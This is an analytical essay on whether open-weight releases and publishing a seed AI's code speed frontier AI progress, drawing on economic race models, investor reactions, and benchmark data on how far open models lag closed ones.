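Training a model also leaves the developer with data, methods and infrastructure that it can use for the next one. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this advantage loses about 40% to 50% of its value a year, compared with 96% for a single version. They base the estimate on how quickly a developer's lead shrinks after a successful release. Publishing a model's weights mainly gives away an asset that was about to lose its value. Publishing the full training method also gives away the longer-lasting advantage, so it is likely to affect future investment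 more.

Open models also put pressure on companies that publish nothing. Between early 2024 and May 2026, the gap in capability between the best open-weight model and the frontier fell by about half, from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect by supposing that every proprietary developer stops improving its models while the free alternatives continue to improve at the frontier's pace. Each developer then loses revenue share at the rate

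sensitivity of demand to capability × market share of the alternatives × growth of the frontier

In their model, the narrower gap raises the alternatives' share from 19% to 39% and the rate from 0.53 to 1.09 log points a year. A developer that stood still would lose about 41% of its share in a year at the lower rate and 66% at the higher one.

This predicted doubling overstates how much the developer's position has changed. In practice, a developer that stopped releasing models would also lose customers to its proprietary rivals, at a total rate of 2.07 log points a year. With three equal proprietary developers, the same formula puts the total at about 2.25 after the gap narrows. Much of the pressure from open models replaces pressure that rivals would have applied anyway. Open models also probably would not keep improving at the same pace if the closed models they learn from stopped improving.

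Release could raise or lower investment in research. A developer under more pressure has to release new models more often to keep its customers. But in the same economic model, a stronger competitor reduces the extra profit from any given improvement for every version with less than about 68% of the market, which includes every version in the data. This is a modern form of Schumpeter's worry that competition reduces the reward for innovation.

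Zhang and colleagues also compare a developer's gain from an improvement with everyone's gain. A developer counts the profit it takes from rivals, which doesn't benefit the industry as a whole, and ignores the benefit to customers beyond the price they pay. They estimate that the profit taken from rivals is 74% as large as the ignored benefit, so developers invest less than would be best for developers and customers together. When the open-weight gap narrows, the ratio falls to 51% and the shortfall grows. Because the shortfall is measured against an ideal level of investment, its growth doesn't show that actual spending fell.

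### What investors did after open releases

Financial markets offer more direct evidence of whether investors expect open models to reduce investment. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) studied 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed. He measured how the interest rate on US government bonds changed from fifteen trading days before each release to fifteen days after.

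The rate on 30-year bonds rose by about 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points around releases of open models and fell by 0.13 to 0.18 around releases of closed ones. Neither the models' capability nor whether an open model came from China explained the difference. Open models may push rates up by leading many more companies to borrow to build their own AI systems. That would increase total investment in AI, though mostly in using it rather than in advancing the frontier.

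Björkegren notes other possible explanations. Investors may expect open models to bring faster growth or a greater risk of catastrophe, either of which could raise long-term rates. The releases may also have coincided with other news. The share prices of large AI companies would be better evidence on the incentive to do frontier research. In 2023 and 2024 these prices fell around open releases relative to closed ones, as one would expect from the incentive argument, but the pattern was weak and partly disappeared when he added the releases of 2025.

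The largest shock came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a cheap and capable reasoning model. The chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in one day. If investors had concluded that frontier research was no longer profitable, spending on it should have fallen soon afterwards.

Spending instead rose steeply. In the weeks after R1's release, the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend about $325 billion on data centres and other capital in 2025, and later forecasts for 2026 exceeded $500 billion. Some of that money is for serving customers, but spending on computing power for research and development alone also grew, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited by Zhang and colleagues. OpenAI spent $8.3 billion on it in 2025, about twice its 2024 total, and Anthropic spent $4.1 billion, nearly three times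 its 2024 total.

These companies might have spent even more without open competitors. They could also keep their own models secret, so we can't infer much from their spending about what would happen under a rule that made them publish. Their spending does suggest that voluntary releases by rivals, even good ones, didn't reduce investment nearly enough to cancel the gains from sharing.

The same figures suggest why. After paying for the computing power that served its customers, OpenAI had about $3.6 billion of its 2025 revenue left, and Anthropic about $1.5 billion. Neither sum covered half the cost of the company's research computing, so most of the money had to come from investors betting on much larger profits later. Openness would reduce this funding mainly by lowering what investors expect the eventual winner to earn. An openness rule would threaten those profits most directly if it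 applied to the final system as well as the earlier models.

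## How release changes the race between developers

Developers are racing for the same profits that investors expect the winner to earn, so release could change how hard they race. The usual argument that release speeds up the race assumes that published code brings rivals closer together and that a closer race runs faster. Either assumption can be wrong. In one recent model, labs that publish everything take almost four times as long to finish as labs that keep secrets.

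### When shared code narrows the gap

Bostrom argues that projects with the same algorithms would differ mainly in computing power and data. He therefore expects more projects to stay near the frontier when development is open. Many countries have computing power, and anyone with enough money can buy more. A breakthrough in algorithms depends more on luck and can put one lab far ahead of richer rivals.

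Suppose one lab has 10 units of computing power and another has 6. The first lab's methods produce 3 units of research per unit of computing power, and the second lab's produce 2. The first lab then does 30 units of research to the second's 12, or 2.5 times as much. If the first lab publishes its methods, the second lab's output rises to 18 units, and the first lab does only about 1.7 times as much.

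If the smaller lab has the better methods instead, it does 18 units of research to the larger lab's 20. Publishing those methods raises the larger lab's output to 30, which widens the gap. The ratio is always 10 to 6 once both labs use the same methods, so publishing narrows the gap only if the ratio was higher before.

A closer race and a faster front-runner are therefore separate effects. In the first case, the gap narrows, but the front-runner still does 30 units of research. In the second, the gap widens and the front-runner does research 50% faster. If a clever lab with few chips released its seed AI, the developer with the most chips might win the race and bring the singularity sooner.

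Bostrom also considers a case in which computing power is already plentiful and superintelligence needs only one more idea. Even a small group could then find that idea, and publishing everything else would leave a great many groups one idea away from superintelligence.

### What teams give up to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of an AI race, is about safety. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Precautions therefore make a team less likely to win but increase the value of winning.

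A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

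s = µ/(en)

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

The table shows the chance of disaster, which equals the average amount of safety the winner gives up. It uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with µ = 1, which means the highest possible capability helps a developer as much as dropping all precautions.

| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
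|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them always mean fewer precautions. Risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, but a team that already knows its own capability may take fewer risks once it knows everyone else's. When all capabilities are public, the most capable team wins, and its safety level equals its capability lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity. If it took more precautions than that, the second team would gain by dropping its own precautions and overtaking it.

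Release could change several of these numbers at once. It lets in teams that had no chance before and can shrink the differences in capability between teams. If two enemy teams know each other's capabilities and the spread between them halves, the chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%.

However, a release could reduce enmity between developers. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to build trust. Bostrom similarly argues that if developers commit to sharing advanced AI, each has less reason to put speed before safety because it expects to benefit even if it loses the race. In the last column of the table, a release that turned two bitter rivals into five developers half as hostile would leave the risk at 67%.

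These results don't include dates, because the model only ranks the teams. To get a date, suppose each extra point of score makes the AI arrive two years earlier. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five makes the AI arrive about 11 months earlier. About seven of those months come from the precautions the winner drops, and four from the higher chance that at least one team is very capable. A disaster doesn't change the date, because it happens after a team has built the AI.

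Skimping on safety brings a singularity sooner when precautions would have taken time or resources from development. Tests may take months after the system is otherwise finished, or safety research may take chips and staff from the next training run. Some precautions also slow the system itself. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A seed AI with that handicap would also improve itself more slowly.

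Other precautions may not slow a project down. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, includes a reply by Miles Brundage, who doubted that the trade-off between safety and capability is so simple. Customers may reward companies that behave well, and an AI that works closely with people may have to be safe to be useful. A rushed project could finish later if an unreliable system spoils its experiments or an accident leads a government to shut it down.

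### Why level rivals spend more

Armstrong and colleagues fix each team's capability, so a team can speed up only by dropping precautions. Economists who study patent races let firms choose how much to spend on research. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, each firm spends less when it has more rivals, while in Tom Lee and Louis Wilde's 1980 model, each spends more. In both models, though, the invention arrives sooner when there are more firms.

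Firms in those models make a single investment choice. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces a later group of models in which firms watch each other's progress and respond to it. In these models, a firm that falls even slightly behind may become discouraged and drop out if the leader can always see it catching up and stay ahead. The leader can then reduce its effort. A laggard with some chance of leapfrogging the leader stays in, and released code could give it that chance.

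A simple contest model, based on one that the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980, gives a sense of how large the effect might be. Two labs compete for a prize worth V, and each lab's chance of winning is its share of their combined research. If one lab gets θ times as much research out of each dollar as the other, both labs choose to spend

Vθ/(1 + θ)²

Two equally productive labs competing for a $100 billion prize spend $25 billion each. If one is four times as productive as the other, each spends $16 billion, and if it is nine times as productive, each spends $9 billion. The stronger lab cuts its spending as much as the weaker one because its rival is less of a threat.

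If a release raised the weaker lab's productivity from a quarter of the leader's to the same level, the two labs' combined spending would therefore rise by 56%. But copying also shrinks the prize, and a 36% smaller prize would cancel that increase.

Philippe Aghion, who also worked on the mouse study, and three co-authors found a similar balance in a 2001 growth model. In their model, a firm that is behind has to catch up before it can overtake, and firms that are level do research to escape competition with each other. A little imitation almost always speeds up growth because it puts more firms level, but too much slows growth because it takes away the reward for pulling ahead. A single release of a seed AI is closer to a little imitation, and a rule requiring immediate publication is closer to too much.

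*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired participants as rival companies. In each of at least five rounds, and ten on average, players chose to develop technology safely or unsafely, and whoever had made the most development steps at the end won. Falling behind drove players towards unsafe development. If companies behave the same way, a release that brought laggards level with the leader might make them less reckless, even if it made the leader more reckless.

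The follower also keeps racing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where two firms choose how fast to develop under a shared risk of disaster. Only the leading firm's capability creates danger, so the follower can catch up without adding to the risk. The model also assumes that development costs nothing, but a real company that is far behind may run out of money even if it wants to continue.

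Rivalry can affect whether superintelligence arrives, as well as when. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance at the same fixed speed and choose only when to stop. Each advance risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the leader never stops earlier than a monopolist would, and it may go further. A close rival could therefore lead a firm to build a superintelligence that a monopolist would not have built, even though the rivalry makes neither firm faster.

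### When full publication slows the race

The result is different when no lab can get ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, which can lower the risk of a catastrophe in which every lab would lose everything.

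A lab in this race has three reasons to hurry. It would rather have its profits sooner, it counts only its own share of the danger it creates, and finishing early improves its chance of winning the market. It therefore accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three labs and Gan's numbers, cumulative hazard must fall by 8.3 percentage points.

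If every lab publishes each finding immediately, all of them advance together and no lab can win the prize by being faster. Each lab's research also moves the shared frontier, so the lab has to take into account all the danger its research adds. The required reduction falls to r, or 0.25 points, and the labs slow down enormously.

| Labs | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
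|---|---|---|---|
| Two, in secret | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, in secret | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, in secret | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, publishing everything at once | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The row for three secret labs is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research.

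A one-time release could have the opposite effect from continuous publication. In Gan's model, if it turned two competitors into four and all four then kept their work secret, the takeoff would shorten from 27.7 months to 14.6. But each newcomer in the model has as much computing power as the existing labs, which code alone wouldn't provide.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study what happens when more firms divide the same total resources. They find that total speed still rises because the firms shift resources from safety to speed. So newcomers might bring a singularity sooner even if they only took chips and staff from existing labs.

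Gan's result for full publication depends heavily on how the model combines the labs' research. The shared frontier advances at a rate set by the average of the labs' research, not the sum, so three labs that share everything go no faster than one. If the labs instead pooled their research perfectly and kept spending half their computing power on it, Gan's formula for the arrival date would give a takeoff of about 12.5 months. Publishing would then delay the end of the takeoff only if the labs cut research to less than about 17% of their computing power.

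The labs must also believe that delay makes them safer. If safety research makes no progress, labs in Gan's model have no reason to slow down, even when they share everything. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more pessimistic view of racing labs. In its model, the shared catastrophe cancels out of each side's decision about when to act, so fear of coming second determines how fast they move.

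Gan notes that real publication would fall short of the ideal, because a delay before publishing restores some of the head start, labs can keep part of their research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. Being first can also be an advantage in an open field. *Racing to Release* (2026) describes a contest for recognition on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and suggests that a model's reception may depend as much on timing as on its potential.

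### Why laggards publish and leaders stay closed

A race gets more open only if somebody chooses to publish, and a lab that wants to win needs a reason to help its rivals. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model this choice. Each team ends up at a position equal to

own progress + community gain from opening + gains from others' openness

The community gain includes bug fixes, improvements by outsiders and easier recruiting. A team's utility is its position minus that of its best rival, so the team cares only about how far ahead or behind it is.

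In a hypothetical race, three teams are at positions 10, 8 and 4. If the last team publishes its code, it gains 2 and each rival gains 1. If the leader publishes instead, it gains 1 and each rival gains 2.

| | Leader | Second team | Last team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opens | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Only the last team opens | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| Only the leader opens | 11 | 10 | 6 |

The last team publishes its code because doing so cuts its distance from the leader from 6 to 5, and the frontier rises from 10 to 11. The leader keeps its code closed because publishing would shrink its lead from 2 to 1. The second team also stays closed if, by publishing, it would gain as much and give its rivals as much as the leader would.

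The frontier rises to 11 if either the leader or the last team releases its code. The leader's release also narrows the gap between the top two teams, which the last team's release leaves unchanged. If both released their code, the frontier would reach 12, so by keeping its code secret, the leader slows its own progress as well as everyone else's. It accepts that loss because releasing the code would help the second team more than it would help the leader.

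In general, a team publishes its code when doing so helps it more than it helps its best rival. Mladenovic and colleagues expect this to be true more often for teams that are behind, because a weak team has little to teach the leaders but may gain a lot from outside help and a better reputation.

A leader would also publish its code if it gained more from doing so than its rivals did. For example, if publishing advanced the leader by 2 and each rival by only 1, a lead of 2 would grow to 3. A leader may therefore be willing to publish work that outsiders can improve but close rivals have already matched.

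Teams can also open partly, for instance by publishing weights without the training method. Suppose the leader is at 10 and its rivals are at 8 and 7. Opening completely would raise the leader by 1, the second team by 0.5 and the third team by 3. The leader does best by opening 40% of the way, which brings both rivals to 8.2 and increases its lead from 2 to 2.2. If it opened any further, the third team would become its closest rival and the lead would shrink.

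The model doesn't include time, so a rise from 10 to 11 could represent a week's progress or a year's. Each team's own progress is fixed, so a leader doesn't work harder when rivals catch up, and a company doesn't lose investors when it publishes. The model adds together the gains from different releases, although in reality two teams that published similar code would give the others little more than one team would.

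The model also leaves out safety. A team loses nothing if criminals misuse what it publishes, and it can't get ahead by dropping precautions. Including misuse would make publishing less attractive to a careful team. If teams could choose their level of precaution, the leader's release could speed up the race by more than the table shows, because a smaller lead would leave the leader less time to be careful.

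### When developers launch their systems

Other models are about when a developer launches a system to the public, whether or not it publishes the code. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, considers two firms whose systems improve the longer they wait to launch. The first to launch takes more than half the market, so each firm wants to launch just before the other.

Suppose a system closes about 39% of the remaining gap to its best possible quality each year, and the discount rate is 10%. A firm with no rival would launch after about 3.6 years, at 83% of the best possible quality. If the firm has a rival and whoever launches first gets 60% of the market, Qi's equation gives a launch after about 1.1 years, at 43% quality. A larger advantage for launching first makes the launch even earlier.

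The rivals launch a weaker system sooner, but quality improves at the same rate in both cases. More frequent launches are therefore poor evidence that a race is bringing superintelligence closer.

A developer can also release a model in stages. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies a lab that first gives a new model to people who defend software against hackers, then decides how long to wait before giving it to everyone. The paper's main calculation puts the best wait at 24 weeks for the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its more capable Claude Mythos Preview. The best wait is shorter when the downsides of waiting are larger.

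Landolt and colleagues leave out competition between labs, but a close rival would presumably give a lab more to lose by waiting. If a lab staged the release of a seed AI in this way, most outside researchers would wait up to 24 weeks to start work on it. The lab could keep using the system in the meantime, so the delay would hold back outsiders' contributions without slowing the lab's own research.

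## What open-weight releases have done to the pace of AI since 2023

Nobody has published a seed AI, so the nearest evidence comes from open-weight models, which companies have released in large numbers since 2023. If publication brings a singularity closer, these releases should have sped up progress in the most capable models.

Open-weight releases are an imperfect comparison for publishing a seed AI's code. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a release usually leaves out the training pipeline and the data. The companies at the frontier have also kept their best systems closed, so nearly every release has come from a lab that was behind. A leader learns less from these releases than it would from a rival's seed AI, so publishing a leading project's full method would probably have a larger effect than they have had.

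### From Llama 2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, calls it the first open model to approach the frontier, though it was still far behind. On the study's combined score for four tests of the period, Llama 2 got 40 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo got 76. A year later Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 reached 86. In December 2024 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 94.1, almost matching the 95.5 of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

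In September 2024 OpenAI launched o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek's R1, the cheap model that alarmed investors in January 2025, could do much the same, and anyone could download it. R1 initially scored about 12 points lower than o1-preview on tests of reasoning, but an update in May 2025 closed the gap.

OpenAI released open-weight models called gpt-oss in August 2025. The larger version scored 141 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from the results of many benchmarks. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, a closed model that scored 150. Alibaba had already released an open-weight model that scored 146, so OpenAI's rivals could already get a stronger model than gpt-oss. That fits the earlier prediction that a leader will publish work its rivals have already matched.

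In 2026 the leading open models have mostly been Chinese. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released the weights of Kimi K3 in July, along with a technical report and some of the software it had used for training. According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), K3 ranked third on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI.

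Moonshot launched an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and released its weights in November. The model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index at launch, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Willison (2026) writes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight model had scored so well against the frontier before.

### How far open models trail closed ones

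Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lagged behind the leading model on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it estimated them many times from random samples of the test results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. By this generous standard, open models were four months behind on average. If the open model's score had to be higher outright, the lag was six months.

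Over the same period, open models trailed the frontier by 8 points on average. The frontier had been rising by about 14 points a year, so this gap equals roughly seven months, which suggests that the stricter estimate is closer to the truth.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests how well models can hack, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper matches each open model with closed models that perform about as well and compares their release dates. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four to seven months behind comparable closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, has newer figures, including results from a test in which models have to reason about photos of furniture assembly.

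| Who measured it | Ability | Period | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI | Hacking | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Visual and spatial reasoning | September 2026 | About 7 months |
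| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The table doesn't show a clear trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed, while Epoch AI found that the general gap had grown slightly.

Cloutier and colleagues get a steadier result by measuring how long open models take to match the closed model that began each new phase of AI. R1's update matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the first reliable agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself). They find that the catch-up time has roughly halved with each phase, but this trend is based on three phases and is affected by the choice of starting model. Open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which came out at about the same time as Opus 4.5 and did better on the same tests.

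All these estimates use release dates, but a company can use a model internally before releasing it. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI launched it. Cloutier and colleagues estimate a delay of about 114 days for Claude Fable 5, assuming that Anthropic finished training the underlying model in mid-February 2026. A leader's real head start in AI research could therefore be several months longer than the table shows.

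### Why the gap is wider on real work

Kimi K3 outscores Claude Fable 5 on the combined benchmarks of Cloutier and colleagues, but they prefer Fable for their daily work. They say this is partly because Anthropic has built better software around its model, and partly because developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test, which raises its score more than its general ability. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see.

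Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, may have a similar effect. It costs little but copies some abilities better than others. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train several smaller models. One with 7 billion parameters scored 93% on a set of competition mathematics problems, close to R1's 97%, but only 49% on graduate-level science questions, where R1 scored 72%. Judged on mathematics alone, the small model would have seemed nearly as good as R1.

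Some weaknesses also show up only on long tasks. On AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier. AISI also had models try to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept up with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

A small difference in reliability could produce a gap like this. A model that succeeds at each step 98% of the time will finish 32 steps in a row about 52% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. It also considers this evidence weaker because it has few simulated networks.

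The gap also varies by subject. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Kimi K3 appeared ten weeks later, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presented it as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. K3 had caught up on general benchmarks, but the news site The Decoder reported that it beat GLM-5.2 and still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested its hacking.

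Some of that difference may now be deliberate. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking material in the model's training data before releasing the weights. Hacking ability is therefore an uncertain guide to how well open models can do AI research. But research involves long chains of work with no public test to train for, so open models are probably more than four months behind in it.

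### What leading labs could learn from open models

A follower can speed up the frontier by publishing a method that the leader adopts. DeepSeek has published at least two good candidates. Multi-head latent attention compresses a language model's running memory of the text it is reading, so the model needs less space on the chip. Group relative policy optimization simplifies trial-and-error training by removing the second network that many earlier systems needed to judge how well the first was doing. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training then makes the better-than-average ones more likely.

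Other open developers adopted these methods, and Moonshot used DeepSeek's memory compression in its Kimi K2 models. It is unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google did too, because they say little about how they build their systems. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that the largest labs can copy smaller ones just as smaller ones copy them, and that copying is easier when the models are open.

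The gain from any one method may be modest. If a leader adopts an open method that cuts the computing power it needs by 10%, and its efficiency would have tripled that year anyway, the method is worth about five weeks of progress. Several such methods would add up, as long as the leader hadn't already found its own versions.

Most of the ideas that changed the field's direction came from the labs with the most computing power. Google and OpenAI developed modern language models, the scaling laws that predict how performance grows with size, and reasoning models. Epoch AI thinks this is partly because testing an idea at scale is expensive. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. A shortage of chips gives smaller labs a reason to try risky ideas that save computing power, but larger labs can use those ideas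 too.

DeepSeek's R1 is a good example of a release that helped followers more than leaders. OpenAI had announced its second reasoning model, o3, a month earlier, so it already knew that the approach worked. It might have learned something about efficiency from R1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing power used for o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess.

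R1 was far more important for other companies. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that some Chinese labs began building such models only after DeepSeek's success. Many caught up with the best open models within about six months.

The clearest case of publication advancing the frontier predates these models. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. This is closer to publishing a seed AI than any open-weight release has been, because a leading lab shared an important idea that its rivals lacked.

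### Research that outsiders do on open models

Releases could also help indirectly by giving more people models to experiment on. Some research is impossible without the weights, including much of the work on how a network represents information. Tse and colleagues add that open models let researchers with little money build on existing systems. Some of them work for Z.ai, which has an interest in the argument, but AISI, which sells no models, also uses open weights for some of its safety research.

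Open models are also cheap. On the tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated an average cost per task of $12.50 for the closed Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. A university with $1,000 could run 80 such tasks on Opus 4.5 or about 3,570 on DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Olmo 3 is a fully open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. It beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on about a sixth as much text, with some help from distillation. A leading lab could use the same techniques if they also work on much larger models and it doesn't already have something better.

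Most outsiders lack the hardware to run or retrain the biggest open models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Loading them at one byte each would take 2.8 terabytes of memory, and retraining the model would take far more. People had downloaded Chinese open-weight language models over 10 billion times by July 2026, according to Xinhua, but most of those downloads can't have been serious attempts to improve a frontier system.

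### Did the frontier speed up after major releases?

If open releases had a large effect on the leaders, the Epoch Capabilities Index might show it. The table gives scores for leading closed models at four dates, with the average rise between dates.

| Date | Model | Score | Average rise since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126 | |
| January 2025 | o3-mini | 142 | 8 points a year |
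| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | 16 points a year |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159 | 13 points a year |

The release of R1 in January 2025 is unlikely to be the reason the frontier rose faster afterwards. Cloutier and colleagues say the frontier hardly advanced between GPT-4 and o1-preview, because OpenAI was working to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster. GPT-4o still scored only 129 in November 2024, so most of the 16-point rise to January 2025 came with the first reasoning models, before R1. The next large step was o3, which scored 147 and which OpenAI had also announced before R1 came out.

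On average, scores rose slightly more slowly after the release of gpt-oss than before it. Each score could be wrong by several points, so the difference is too small to mean much, but the scores show no sign of an acceleration.

Progress in programming shows no obvious break either. In early 2025, researchers extended the trend on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, and predicted that the best score would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, reports that the forecast was largely correct.

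Leading companies now launch models about four times as often as in the first phase. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that the average interval between frontier launches fell from 213 days in that phase to 51 days in the current one. The rise in the index less than doubled, so much of the change seems to be companies releasing progress in smaller pieces.

### Why faster followers don't prove a faster leader

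Suppose the best open lab is a year behind the leading lab, and published methods cut that lag to four months without changing the leader's pace. The open lab will then reach superintelligence eight months sooner, but the leader will still get there first, on the same date as before.

Followers can change the date of a singularity only by affecting the leader or overtaking it. They might affect the leader by competing with it, though closed rivals already put much the same pressure on it.

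Nobody can observe what the closed labs would have done if Meta and DeepSeek had published nothing. Spending on chips grew rapidly in the same years as the major open releases, and reasoning models arrived then too. The releases, the spending or the reasoning models could each explain faster progress at the frontier. An unchanged pace would be just as ambiguous, since progress might have slowed without the releases.

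Better evidence would be an open lab that was first to a major new ability, or records showing that a leading lab had built on an open method. Open models have occasionally led in narrow areas. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that Kimi K2.5 was the best at searching and browsing the web when it came out in January 2026. But a closed lab began each of the three phases that Cloutier and colleagues identify.

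The record so far suggests that open-weight releases have changed the timing of frontier progress only slightly, perhaps by a few months at most. The effect could be larger than the record shows, because closed labs leave little public evidence when they borrow methods from open releases.

### Companies that stopped publishing

Several leading companies began publishing less even as followers released more. OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-3 in a 2020 paper but disclosed neither for GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic went further in 2026 and kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of the model's hacking ability. Restricting access in this way also makes distillation harder, since rivals can't easily collect answers from a model they can't use.

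Meta's shift away from open releases was the most visible. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". But when Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, outsiders could use it only through Meta's own service. Epoch AI reports that Meta planned to offer open versions of its new models eventually.

Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, and Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's data from that month, scored 152. At the frontier's recent pace, that difference represents about three months of progress. The measured gap between open and closed models can therefore change by months because one company decides to keep its weights closed, even if nobody's research speeds up or slows down.

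Companies have moved both toward and away from releasing weights. Baidu had been committed to closed models but released the weights of ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's example. Alibaba kept some of its strongest models closed in 2025 and early 2026, then announced in July that it would release the weights of Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters.

Companies short of computing power have a particular reason to release their models' weights. Three days after launching Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it couldn't meet the demand. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that releasing the weights let other companies run K3 on their own machines, so Moonshot could reach more users without buying more chips. If Moonshot later acquired enough chips to serve those users itself, it would have less reason to keep releasing its best models.

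## How long a closed project can keep its lead

When a company stops publishing, its discoveries still reach its rivals, but later. People change jobs, spies copy files, and competitors study the finished product or have the same idea themselves. Leak time is how long it takes rivals to get a secret method in one of these ways. If it is short, a closed race works much like an open one, so publishing the code can't make a singularity come much sooner.

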